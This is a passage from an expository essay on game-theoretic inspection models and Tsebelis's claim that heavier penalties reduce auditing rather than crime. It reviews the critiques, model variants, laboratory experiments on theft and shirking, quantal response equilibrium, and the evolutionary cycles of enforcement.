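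His main target was the economic theory of crime. In Becker's model, an offender faces a given chance of punishment, so a heavier penalty makes the offence less attractive. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) describes the policy conclusion as combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anybody.

An example with a varied population of taxpayers shows where the two accounts diverge. Their gains from cheating range evenly from 1 to 5, while the penalty is still 10, the audit cost 1 and the detection bonus 5. If the revenue service audits 42% of returns, the expected penalty for cheating is 4.2, and the 20% of taxpayers with gains above 4.2 cheat. If the penalty rises to 11 and the audit rate stays at 42%, the expected penalty becomes 4.62 and only 9.5% of taxpayers cheat. At a penalty of 12, nobody does. This is Becker's deterrence,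 and it is correct as long as the audit rate doesn't change.

When 9.5% of taxpayers cheat, an audit brings the service 0.475 on average and costs it 1, so the service cuts back until 20% of taxpayers cheat again. This happens at an audit rate of about 38%. With a penalty of 20, the audit rate ends up at 21%, but the share of taxpayers who cheat is 20% in every case. Tsebelis accepts that people may well cheat less in the short run after a penalty goes up, but his claim is about the equilibrium that follows once the police have noticed.

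The example also shows that the result holds when agents' gains from dishonesty differ. The dishonest share is still *c*/*b*, and the differences affect only the audit rate needed to keep it there. That rate is 42% here, rather than 30%, because it has to deter everyone with a gain below 4.2.

### What the argument assumes

Tsebelis's result depends on several premises. He states the first explicitly, and the others are implicit in his payoff table and his choice of Nash equilibrium.

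1. The agent prefers to cheat if nobody audits and to be honest if somebody does. The supervisor prefers to audit a cheat and to leave an honest agent alone.
2. Neither player can fix its behaviour in advance, so each responds to what the other does.
3. The choices are all or nothing. The agent is honest or dishonest, with no degrees in between.
4. The penalty hurts the agent and makes no difference to the supervisor.
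5. Every audit costs the same, however many the supervisor carries out, and the supervisor can carry out as many or as few as it likes.
6. The players actually reach the equilibrium.

Under these assumptions, the equilibrium rate of dishonesty is *c*/*b*, which does not depend on the penalty *P*. A heavier penalty lowers only the audit rate, *g*/*P*.

The key premise is the fifth, that the supervisor is free to cut audits and each audit costs the same. Whenever dishonesty falls below *c*/*b*, the supervisor loses on every audit and saves the same amount on each one it drops, so it keeps dropping them until dishonesty rises back to *c*/*b*. If the supervisor cannot cut audits, or saves less with each one it cuts, some of the deterrent effect may remain.

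Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to rewards. In his model, social policy that makes an honest life more attractive should have no more effect on crime than punishment. If every honest agent in the running example receives a reward of 1, the net gain from cheating falls from 3 to 2 and the audit rate falls from 30% to 20%, but dishonesty stays at 20%. Only a reward above 3, which removes the temptation, makes the agent honest. Tsebelis therefore advises anyone who wants less deviance to change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

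Even so, he suggests that the head of an organisation will want to raise both rewards and penalties to spend less on monitoring, and will have to weigh the saving against the anxiety that harsh penalties cause. There is a real saving only where cheating does its harm whether or not anybody catches it. If the detection bonus stands for harm that an audit averts, there is no net saving. In that case, doubling the penalty in the running example means the supervisor spends 0.15 less per encounter on audits but loses 0.15 more to undetected cheating.

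### The first replies

Some results of this kind already existed. Wittman's *Counter-intuitive results in game theory* (1985) had appeared four years earlier, and Spengler (2012) points out in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* that Graetz and co-authors had developed a similar model in 1986, in work on tax evasion. But Tsebelis argued generally against a whole style of policy analysis, and others soon replied.

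In the exchange *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook criticised Tsebelis's analysis. Bianco wanted a repeated game. Spengler summarises the two critics as claiming that repetition, or more players, might lead to different results. That is a fair warning about the second premise, because a supervisor who will meet the same agents again may keep auditing at a loss to protect its reputation. It does not show that the reasoning about the one-shot game is mistaken. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, judged that Tsebelis's critique of policy analysis had so far "weathered the storm of commentaries", although Franckx lists their article among the criticisms.

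In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) named the result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and set out to show how narrow its conditions are.

Their first objection is that the police often move first. A police force that announces a policy and sticks to it, even when it would rather not, is no longer choosing a best response, so the proposition fails. Tsebelis thought in 1989 that he had covered this case. He argued that if the police choose a rate above the equilibrium one, the public will stop violating the law and the police will then want to cut back. This shows that the police would be tempted to break their promise, but the temptation matters only if nothing holds them to it.

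Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is to the all-or-nothing choices. They find that when criminals can choose how much crime to commit, and the police how much effort to make, there are pure equilibria in which the penalty matters even if both sides move at once. With discrete options the proposition can hold, but only for small enough changes in the payoffs. They compare the agent to a shopper who has to buy fifty apples or none, and who may ignore a fall in price that would have led her to buy two or three if the shop sold them singly.

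### A choice of crimes

Tsebelis had already considered agents who can choose among several crimes. He claimed that if such a game has no pure equilibrium, it has exactly one mixed equilibrium, and that a change in one player's payoffs then either leaves that player's mixture unchanged or changes which actions the player mixes. But the mixed equilibrium need not be unique. If two copies of Matching Pennies are placed side by side, with payoffs raised so that both players prefer meeting in either copy to missing each other, the combined game has no pure equilibrium but has a separate mixed one in each copy. The second part of his claim allows for the exception that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen build on, since an agent who changes which actions it mixes has changed its behaviour.

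A small extension of the running example shows how this happens. The agent can now also commit a petty dishonesty, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, and the supervisor earns a bonus of 2 for catching it. At an audit rate of 30%, petty dishonesty brings the agent −0.2 on average, so the agent never chooses it and the equilibrium is the same as before.

If the penalty for serious dishonesty rises while the petty penalty stays at 4, only the audit rate changes until the serious penalty reaches 12, as Tsebelis predicts. At that point the audit rate has fallen to 25%, where petty dishonesty breaks even. Above 12, the agent gives up serious dishonesty and mixes honesty with petty dishonesty instead, and the audit rate stays at 25% however high the serious penalty goes. Catching petty dishonesty is worth only 2 to the supervisor, so the agent has to cheat half the time for auditing to be worthwhile.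 The heavier penalty therefore replaces serious dishonesty in 20% of encounters with petty dishonesty in 50%.

If the bonus for catching petty dishonesty is only 0.5, less than an audit costs, the agent's behaviour changes more drastically, and a penalty of 20 for serious dishonesty leaves it never honest. It cheats seriously 11% of the time and pettily 89% of the time, while the audit rate drops to 12.5%. In all these equilibria, the supervisor's average bonus from an audit equals the audit cost of 1. If the bonus measures harm, the penalty has therefore changed the kind of dishonesty but not the total harm.

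In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis answered his critics with two new models, one with many strategies and one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs, and reported the same result from both. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed the contrary findings of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen to their non-linear payoff functions.

Franckx tries to settle the question with a model in which an individual chooses among several levels of spending on, say, pollution control, and an agency that cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance decides how often to inspect. His results partly support both sides. The individual mixes between two levels of spending, and the schedule of fines determines which two, so a large enough change in the fines can replace one pair with another. For a given pair, however, the fines do not affect how often the individual chooses each level, because those frequencies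 depend only on the agency's gains and costs from inspecting.

His model also has pure equilibria in which the penalty matters directly. If the violation that leaves the individual best off after the fine is still worth inspecting, the individual always commits it and the agency always inspects. A small change in the fines then has no effect, but a large one may make another level of violation better for the individual.

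### Where the penalty does reduce dishonesty

Changing what the supervisor pays, earns or can manage has a larger effect than giving the agent more options. The table shows the running example with penalties of 10 and 20, first unchanged and then with one change at a time.

| Version of the game | Dishonesty, penalty 10 | Dishonesty, penalty 20 | Audit rate, penalty 10 | Audit rate, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
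| Every audit costs 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Each further audit costs more | 20% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Supervisor keeps half the penalty | 20% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Supervisor can audit 20% at most | 100% | 20% | 20% | 15% |

A constant cost per audit is a convenient assumption and often a false one. A supervisor usually has some capacity that would otherwise stand idle, after which it has to pay overtime and then hire. Kolokoltsov and colleagues allow for this in their evolutionary model by giving the inspector a general cost function for law enforcement. Suppose that at audit rate *a* the cost of a little more auditing is

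*c*′(*a*) = (10/3)*a*

At an audit rate of 30% this marginal cost is 1, so when the penalty is 10 the result matches the original example and 20% of agents cheat. If the penalty doubles to 20, the supervisor still halves its audits, because a rate of 15% is enough to deter the agent. But at that rate one more audit costs only 0.5 and is worth making as long as at least 10% of agents cheat, so dishonesty falls to 10%. For any penalty *P* above 3, the rate of dishonesty in this version is 2/*P*. Dishonesty now also depends on the gain from cheating. If the gain doubles to 6 while the penalty stays at 10, the audit rate has to be 60%, the marginal cost is 2, and dishonesty rises to 40%.

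If auditing has economies of scale, so that each further audit costs less than the one before, a heavier penalty again has no effect on the amount of cheating. The supervisor does best to audit either nobody or everybody, and in equilibrium it chooses at random between the two. The relevant cost is then that of auditing everybody, which is a fixed sum.

Audit costs can also rise because supervisors differ, even if each supervisor's cost is constant. In the earlier purification example, where the gain and the audit cost varied and were private, the agent was honest about 83% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 20 raises this to about 86%, because fewer audits are needed and the supervisors with the highest costs stop auditing. Tsebelis's 1993 model also had uncertainty on both sides, but the penalty did not affect crime, so the penalty's effect must depend on exactly what the players don't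 know about each other.

If the supervisor keeps the fine, a heavier penalty reduces dishonesty by raising the supervisor's bonus rather than by changing its cost. Franckx rules this out by assuming that fines do not go to the agency, whereas in the game of Kolokoltsov and his co-authors the inspector keeps the whole fine. Keeping part of the fine is enough. If the supervisor keeps half, a penalty of 10 gives it the usual bonus of 5 and a penalty of 20 gives it 10, so dishonesty falls from 20% to 10%. If it has a fixed bonus of 4 and also keeps a tenth of the penalty, the same doubling raises its total bonus from 5 to 6 and reduces dishonesty from 20% to about 17%.

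A heavier penalty can also lower the inspector's bonus for a catch. An inspector who thinks the new penalty far too harsh may get less satisfaction from a catch, or may dread the appeal that is sure to follow. If the bonus falls from 5 to 4, dishonesty rises to 25%. A legislator who raises penalties therefore needs to know how the people who enforce them will feel about it. Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, model the chance of arrest as the result of a police officer's own trade-offs.

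Limited audit capacity is probably the most common departure from the basic game. A supervisor with too few auditors cannot reach the deterrence threshold. If it can audit at most 20% of encounters, a penalty of 10 never deters an agent who gains 3 from cheating, so the agent cheats every time. The supervisor profits from every audit but cannot do more. Raising the penalty to 14 changes nothing, but above 15 the threshold falls below 20% and honesty jumps from 0 to 80%. Further increases only reduce the number of audits. A supervisor that can audit only 1% of encounters needs a penalty above 300 to get the same result.

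When taxpayers differ in how much they gain from cheating, a heavier penalty reduces cheating gradually instead of all at once. Suppose their gains range from 1 to 5 and the revenue service can audit 20% of them. Then 75% cheat when the penalty is 10, 50% when it is 15, and 25% when it is 20. Over this range the service audits as much as it can, so the chance of detection is fixed and Becker's model applies. At a penalty of 21 the share who cheat reaches 20%. Beyond that point the service begins to use fewer of its auditors, and the share stays at 20% however heavy the penalty. Whether the evidence appears to support Becker or Tsebelis therefore depends on how well staffed the service is.

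### When the offence takes two people

Spengler tests the result differently, by adding a third player. A briber decides whether to bribe an official, the official decides whether to do the favour in return, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. When penalties on the official are so low that the official always does the favour when bribed, Tsebelis's result still holds. When all three players randomise, penalties do affect how much corruption there is, but the effect depends on which player is penalised.

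The official returns the favour for a benefit such as trust or future business, and is indifferent between returning it and not at only one inspection rate. That rate depends on the official's own penalty for returning the favour, so a heavier penalty on the briber cannot change it. Bribers will therefore go on bribing only if officials become more reliable in returning the favour, which leaves more completed deals for the inspector to find. Bribes then have to become rarer to keep the inspector indifferent, but not by enough to offset the officials' greater reliability.

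In an invented example, the bribe is 3, the favour is worth 10 to the briber, and the official gains 2 from returning it. The briber risks a penalty of 5 for bribing and 10 for taking the favour, and the official risks 10 for granting it. After costs, the inspector earns 4 from catching a completed deal and 1 from catching a bribe that brought no favour, and loses 1 if there was no bribe. Bribes then occur in 29% of cases and completed deals in 14%. Raising the penalty for bribing from 5 to 15 reduces bribes to 24% but increases completed deals to 18%. Doubling the official's penalty instead increases bribes to 32% and reduces completed deals to 12%. Spengler concludes that the law should punish officials heavily for returning favours, and bribers as lightly as it can. One payoff table is weak support for that conclusion, which also depends on the inspector never taking a bribe.

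### What the crime figures can show

Tsebelis offers what he calls indirect evidence from outside the model. He quotes Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime or to estimate by how much. Some studies linked heavier penalties to less crime and others to more, and Tsebelis suggests that the latter may reflect governments becoming stricter when crime rises. The lack of a clear effect is compatible with his theory, but it is just as compatible with a modest effect hidden by poor data.

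In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo later rebuilt the game using findings from studies conducted mainly in the United Kingdom, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though this effect is less certain than that of incentives for people who obey the law. This contradicts Tsebelis's claims about both penalties and rewards.

Tsebelis's more distinctive prediction is that enforcement slackens after a penalty goes up, and crime then comes back. His model and Becker's both allow crime to fall at first, so an early drop can't distinguish them. Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the assumption that play ever reaches the equilibrium, and argue that heavy penalties can suppress crime in finite populations. To tell these accounts apart, a researcher has to change only the penalty and then track both cheating and inspection for long enough to see whether the early effects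 last. This is far easier with volunteers in a laboratory than with a police force.

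## Do people play audit games as the theory predicts?

Researchers can test the mixed equilibrium in a laboratory by changing one payoff and observing how both players respond. The equilibrium predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce auditing without changing dishonesty, while a larger detection bonus or a lower audit cost will reduce dishonesty without changing auditing.

### Stealing from strangers

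Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction about penalties with real thefts of small sums. He divided 196 subjects into "inspectees", who could steal money from each other, and "inspectors", who could pay to catch them. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The inspectees first earned money in a quiz. Everyone then kept their role for 30 rounds, and a computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each round.

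A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points, and the inspector received 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15, and half of the sessions began with the heavier penalty. In equilibrium, the theft rate should be 5/10, or 50%, at both penalties, while the inspection rate should fall from 5/6 at the lighter penalty to 5/25 at the heavier one. The victim's loss doesn't affect these rates, because a player's decision to steal doesn't change whether that player is robbed.

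| | Predicted | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the single-round averages. The heavier penalty reduced both inspection and theft, whereas Tsebelis predicted that it would reduce only inspection. According to Rauhut's 2006 conference slides, *Crime and Punishment*, inspection fell by 15 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63, and theft fell by 21 points, compared with a predicted 0.

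The thieves' behaviour makes more sense given how often the inspectors checked. Taking the midpoints of the ranges, inspectors checked about 55% of the time under the light penalty, well below the deterrence threshold of 83%, so a theft earned 1.7 points on average. Under the heavy penalty they checked about 42% of the time, twice the threshold for that penalty, so a theft lost 5.6 points on average. It was therefore sensible to steal less under the heavy penalty. The departure from the theory began with the inspectors, who hardly reacted to a large change in the penalty.

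The inspectors may have had too little at stake to work out how often inspectees stole. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector. An inspection cost the inspector 10 cents and could bring in 20.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, then tested the other prediction on 200 subjects by changing the inspectors' incentives. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts. They also led to more inspections, which the theory does not predict. Rauhut calls the effect of a player's payoffs on the opponent's behaviour the "strategic incentive effect", and their effect on the player's own behaviour the "own incentive effect". Only the strategic effect should occur in the mixed equilibrium, but Rauhut found both in his two experiments.

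### Choosing the better action most of the time

A player in a Nash equilibrium takes the better action every time, however small its advantage. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, relaxes this. Players take the better action more often than the worse one, and the larger its advantage, the more often they take it. In the usual version, the probability of taking an action when there is one alternative is

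1 / (1 + exp(−λ × advantage))

where the advantage is the difference in average payoff between the two actions. The number λ measures how precisely players choose. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they come closer to always taking the better action. At λ = 1, a player takes an action that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 units 95% of the time.

It is still an equilibrium because each player responds to what the other actually does, including mistakes. It also resembles Harsanyi's purification, where small private differences in payoffs decide what each player does, but here the differences do not shrink to zero.

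In the running example, the two advantages are the margins 10*a* − 3 for honesty and 4 − 5*h* for auditing. With λ = 1, the two rates must satisfy

*h* = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 10*a*))

*a* = 1 / (1 + exp(5*h* − 4))

The solution is an honesty rate of 83% and an audit rate of 46%. Changing one payoff at a time and solving again gives the following rates.

| | Dishonesty, Nash | Dishonesty, λ = 1 | Audits, Nash | Audits, λ = 1 |
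|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| Penalty 20 instead of 10 | 20% | 4% | 15% | 31% |
| Bonus 10 instead of 5 | 10% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

As in Rauhut's findings, a heavier penalty now reduces both dishonesty and auditing, while a larger bonus reduces dishonesty but increases auditing.

The penalty affects dishonesty because the supervisor no longer cuts audits enough to offset it. For dishonesty to stay at 17% when the penalty is 20, the audit rate would have to fall to 23%. But a supervisor with this level of noise audits 27% of the time even when every agent is honest and each audit loses 1. The extra audits lower the expected payoff from cheating, so agents cheat less.

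Rauhut and Junker reached a similar explanation by simulation. Their simulated players remember how often past opponents stole or inspected, and choose the action with the highest payoff against that average. When the researchers added random noise to the players' estimates of what opponents do, no amount of it reproduced the observed combinations of theft and inspection. When they added it to the whole decision instead, the simulation matched the data well with a mixture of about half calculation and half noise. They concluded that punishment deters crime only because people are not fully rational, contrary to the usual view that penalties deter rational offenders.

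That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because noise of a constant size doesn't fit the thefts very well. Under the light penalty, participants stole about 64% of the time when theft brought an average profit of 1.7 points. A quantal response with the same λ predicts that they would steal only 13% of the time when theft brought an average loss of 5.6 points, but they stole about 44% of the time. Rauhut and Junker's model may do better because it divides payoffs by the largest possible one before adding the noise, so the noise can grow with the stakes.

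Some of the apparent noise also comes from lasting differences between people. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, if a typical inspectee steals half the time, one who is a standard deviation more inclined to steal does so 75% of the time. Inspectors differed about as much. The group averages therefore come from a population somewhere between the two imagined earlier, one in which everyone randomises at the same rate and one in which each person always does the same thing.

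If mistakes explain the gap between theory and behaviour, more time to think should narrow it. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, found some evidence of this in a pilot of his three-player bribery game. Before learning their roles, subjects used sliders to set the probability of bribing, of returning the favour and of inspecting, instead of choosing an action directly. In one of the two sessions, subjects had more time and pen and paper, and their choices were closer to the equilibrium.

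The theory predicted that a heavier penalty for officials would reduce completed deals and a heavier penalty for bribers would increase them. The average probabilities of bribing, returning the favour and inspecting mostly moved in the predicted directions, but not by the predicted amounts. As a result, the data suggest that a heavier penalty for either party may reduce corruption. Spengler could infer little from individual subjects' choices, and a pilot of two sessions is too small to show whether punishing bribers more heavily increases corruption.

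### Employers who inspect too much

In *Encouraging compliance* (2014), Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen compared fines for cheating with bonuses for people found to be complying. Standard theory predicts that the fines reduce cheating and the bonuses increase it. These predictions make sense if the supervisor keeps the fines and pays the bonuses, because a fine then adds to the detection bonus, while a payment to every honest person audited works as an empty-audit charge. In the running example, a payment of 1 would raise dishonesty from 20% to 33%. In the experiment, fines deterred cheating.

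The same four researchers later studied longer relationships in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016). They paired 178 subjects at the University of Nottingham as employers and employees, and each pair stayed together for at least 70 rounds. An employee who shirked saved 15 points of effort but lost a wage of 20 points if the employer inspected. Inspecting cost the employer 15 points but saved the 20-point wage if the employee had shirked. In the one-shot equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time.

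In the 17 pairs who played this game without further options, employers inspected 70% of the time, and by the last third of the experiment they inspected at the predicted rate of 75%. But employees shirked only 46% of the time.

Noise alone cannot explain these averages at any value of λ. With shirking at 46%, an inspection saved an employer 9.2 points on average and cost 15, so employers who chose the better action more often than the worse one would have inspected less than half the time. Shirking saved an employee 15 points and lost 14 on average, so employees who chose the same way would have shirked more than half the time. The employers inspected more, and the employees worked more, than players who care only about the current round would have.

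The most likely reason is that the subjects also cared about later rounds. An employer who will face the same employee again may accept a loss on an inspection now to discourage shirking later. Bianco had raised a similar objection to Tsebelis. Nosenzo and colleagues show that the repeated game has equilibria in which employees work most of the time without inspections. Their experiment is therefore a weaker test of the one-shot theory than Rauhut's, in which subjects faced new opponents every round.

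In four other versions, the employer could also spend up to 5 points to punish or reward the employee, who lost or gained three times the amount spent. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, while others could do it whether or not they had inspected.

| The employer's extra option | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% |
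| Reward, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% |
| Punish, with or without inspecting | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, with or without inspecting | 32% | 15% |

In a single round, a selfish employer would use none of these options, since the employer loses every point spent, and the inspection and shirking rates would stay at 75%. Actual employers used them freely. When they could reward without inspecting, they rewarded 95% of the uninspected employees who had worked. Punishment seems to have worked mainly as a threat. Where employers could punish only after an inspection, 48% of employees who received the maximum punishment shirked again in the next round, compared with 50% of those who were caught but not punished. The size of the effect on the employee also mattered, as neither punishments nor rewards made a significant difference in sessions where each point the employer spent took away or added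 only one point.

### Caution, conscience and slow learning

Risk aversion is an obvious alternative to noise, but it cannot explain why a heavier penalty reduced theft in Rauhut's experiment. In the running example, honesty has a guaranteed payoff, while cheating and auditing are both gambles. If both players weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, an audit rate of 18% is enough to deter the agent, and the supervisor needs dishonesty to reach 33% before an audit seems worthwhile. Risk aversion can therefore change how much cheating there is. But that 33% depends only on the supervisor's payoffs, so a heavier penalty does not change it. Risk aversion also implies that inspection under the heavy penalty should have been below 20%, when it was about twice that.

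Many people also dislike cheating, regardless of the gain. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found that their subjects stole far less often than the expected payoffs would suggest. In the basic theory, this dislike has the same effect as a smaller gain from cheating, so it usually lowers the audit rate but not the rate of dishonesty. With noisy choice, it does reduce dishonesty. In the running example with λ = 1, a dislike that lowers the agent's payoff from cheating by 1 unit reduces dishonesty from 17% to 12%.

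Conscience may help to explain why so many employees in the Nottingham experiment chose to work. It does less to explain the thefts in the Leipzig experiment, where subjects facing the light penalty stole well over half the time. Perhaps people feel less guilty about robbing somebody who can rob them in the same round.

Slow learning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty may reduce cheating until inspectors adjust, so 15 rounds may have been too few to refute him. Rauhut compared his subjects' choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which each player responds to the average of opponents' past choices. He concluded that people learn only slowly in inspection situations.

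The evidence on changes over time is mixed. According to *Crime and Punishment*, theft drifted upwards in the sessions that began with the light penalty but showed no trend in those that began with the heavy one. At Nottingham, shirking stayed roughly constant and far from the one-shot prediction for 70 rounds, and the main results were the same in the second half of the experiment. Those employees had plenty of time to learn, but they were learning to deal with one particular employer.

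In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) measured directly whether agents expect the supervisor to react to a penalty at all. They ran an online experiment with 675 subjects in the summer of 2025. In each group of three, one person could take 1,500 points, worth nearly 9 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and a higher probability cost more. The potential taker saw the sanction but not the probability, and earned money for guessing the probability correctly. Subjects played the game only once, so they could not learn from experience.

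When a person had chosen the sanction, the enforcers picked higher detection probabilities for higher sanctions, which is the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. The potential takers, however, expected about the same probability on average whatever the sanction. When a computer drew the sanction at random, neither the actual nor the expected probability changed with the sanction.

This doesn't refute the argument for the penalty paradox, because detection saved the donation instead of earning the enforcer a bounty. The enforcers therefore had no financial motive to cut back when there was less to catch. The results are more informative about the agents. An agent who expects the same chance of detection at every penalty is like the offender in Becker's model, and a heavier penalty should deter him fully until he learns from experience that the chance changes.

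People may give the penalty even less attention than that. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the sanction. Rauhut's subjects did steal less when the penalty rose, but their theft rate of 44% was still far too high for people who stood to lose 5.6 points each time. Partial insensitivity to the size of penalties would explain both findings better than random mistakes do.

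### From students to tax inspectors

These experiments involved small penalties and frequent audits. Rauhut's heavy penalty was 2.50 euros, five times the gain from a theft. In the experiment of Friehe and colleagues, a taker who was caught lost at most 20 euros, including the money taken back. We can learn little from such small losses about how people react when they could lose a career or their freedom.

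Rauhut's theory predicted an inspection rate of at least 20%, and the actual rate was well above that minimum. Many real supervisors audit far less often, and the choice between the Nash and quantal response models matters most when audits should be rare. With a penalty of 300 in the running example, the Nash equilibrium has an audit rate of 1% and dishonesty of 20%. Quantal response with λ = 1 predicts practically no dishonesty and an audit rate of 27%, because the supervisor keeps making audits that lose money. A student might do that when each audit loses only a few cents. A revenue service that has to justify its budget probably would not, and if it stopped, the heavy penalty would also deter less.

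None of these experiments recruited professional auditors. Rauhut drew his subjects from a pool of students at Leipzig, and the Nottingham subjects came from a university mailing list. About 31% of Friehe and colleagues' subjects were not students, but they were still volunteers in an experiment that lasted an hour or less. Professional auditors might come closer to the equilibrium because they have experience and more at stake. They might also depart from it in their own way, for example by following rules or quotas that don't depend on how much cheating there is.

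The laboratory supervisors at both Leipzig and Nottingham also had the advantage of learning after every round what the agent had done, even if they had not inspected. Real supervisors who skip an audit usually never find out whether it would have caught anything. They estimate how many people cheat mainly from the audits they do make, so the fewer they make, the longer they take to notice that cheating has increased.

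## Does play settle down or keep cycling?

Suppose the agent's honesty rate slips from its equilibrium value of 80% to 75%, while the audit rate stays at its equilibrium value of 30%. The agent is still indifferent between honesty and cheating, so it has no reason to correct the slip. But an audit now earns the supervisor 0.25 on average, so the supervisor audits more, and the agent becomes more honest in response. The supervisor keeps adding audits until honesty is back at 80%. By then the audit rate is well above 30%, so honesty continues to rise past 80%. A change in one player's rate alters only the other player's incentive, so play that starts away from a mixed-strategy equilibrium need not settle there.

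### The game in motion

Evolutionary game theory makes this precise by replacing the two players with two large populations. Now and then somebody compares notes with a peer and, if the peer's action paid better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. In very large populations this kind of imitation leads to the replicator equations. For the running example they are

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(10*a* − 3)

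d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*)(4 − 5*h*)

The last bracket in each line is the margin we saw earlier, for honesty in one line and for auditing in the other. The factors in front make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing, because imitation requires both someone to copy and someone to do the copying.

Both rates stay constant at the four corners, where all members of each population take the same action. Near a corner, the share of a population taking a rare action grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to that action's payoff advantage or disadvantage.

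| Corner | A few deviating agents | A few deviating supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, unaudited | Cheats spread at rate 3 | Auditors die out at rate 1 |
| Dishonest, unaudited | Honest agents die out at rate 3 | Auditors spread at rate 4 |
| Dishonest, audited | Honest agents spread at rate 7 | Non-auditors die out at rate 4 |
| Honest, audited | Cheats die out at rate 7 | Non-auditors spread at rate 1 |

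Every corner is a saddle, which attracts in one direction and repels in the other. Play can linger near a corner, but it always leaves.

The rates also stay constant at the mixed equilibrium. If *u* is a small deviation of the honesty rate from 0.8 and *v* is a small deviation of the audit rate from 0.3, the equations reduce to d*u*/d*t* = 1.6*v* and d*v*/d*t* = −1.05*u*. Neither deviation appears in its own equation, so nothing damps or amplifies it. The equilibrium is therefore a centre, meaning that nearby play circles it.

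Larger deviations circle too. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that never changes during play:

*h*⁴(1 − *h*) *a*³(1 − *a*)⁷

The conserved quantity is largest at the mixed equilibrium, and every smaller value corresponds to a closed loop around it. Play stays forever on the loop where it starts. Ishikawa and Fontanari, who derive the general form of this quantity, call the loops stable limit cycles in their abstract. That is a slip, because a stable limit cycle draws in play from nearby, whereas here a small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring loop.

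On one such loop, honesty varies between 50% and 96% and the audit rate between 13% and 52%. When honesty peaks at 96%, the average payoff from an audit is −0.82, so supervisors audit less. Once the audit rate drops below 30%, cheating has a higher payoff than honesty and starts to spread. The audit rate falls to its low of 13% as honesty drops to 80%, then rises because auditing is worthwhile again. Honesty keeps falling until the audit rate is back at 30%, when honesty reaches its low of 50% and the average payoff from an audit is 1.5. The audit rate then climbs to 52%, honesty recovers, and play returns to where the loop began.

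### What the averages hide

Over a full loop, the audit rate averages exactly 30% and the honesty rate exactly 80%. Dividing the first equation by *h*(1 − *h*) turns its left side into the rate of change of the log-odds of honesty. The log-odds return to their starting value after one loop, so the right side, 10*a* − 3, must average zero. The same argument with the second equation gives the honesty rate. The average payoffs also match those at the equilibrium.

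The penalty paradox therefore holds even when play never reaches equilibrium. Cressman, Wen and Morrison (1998), in *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Crime*, found the same pattern in a model whose second population is property owners who can take precautions against theft. Crime rises and falls in cycles, and its average does not depend on the sanction. More public policing raises average crime up to a threshold level of policing, presumably because owners then take fewer precautions. Policing beyond that level lowers average crime.

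Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, derived the cycles and the unchanged average for the inspection game itself, and extended the result to a broad class of rules under which actions with higher payoffs spread. He also allowed for cautious players, who choose whatever guarantees them the highest payoff. In the running example, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by always being honest, which is also its equilibrium payoff, so it loses nothing by being cautious. Even if some players in both populations are cautious, average offending stays at the equilibrium value.

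But a heavier penalty does change the size of the swings. Suppose that at the start half of the agents are dishonest and half of the supervisors audit. With a penalty of 10, dishonesty swings between 1.5% and 61%. With a penalty of 20, it swings between 0.014% and 89%. The average is 20% in both cases. If the harm from cheating grows faster than the number of cheats, as it might where many violations at once overwhelm a system, the heavier penalty leads to more harm.

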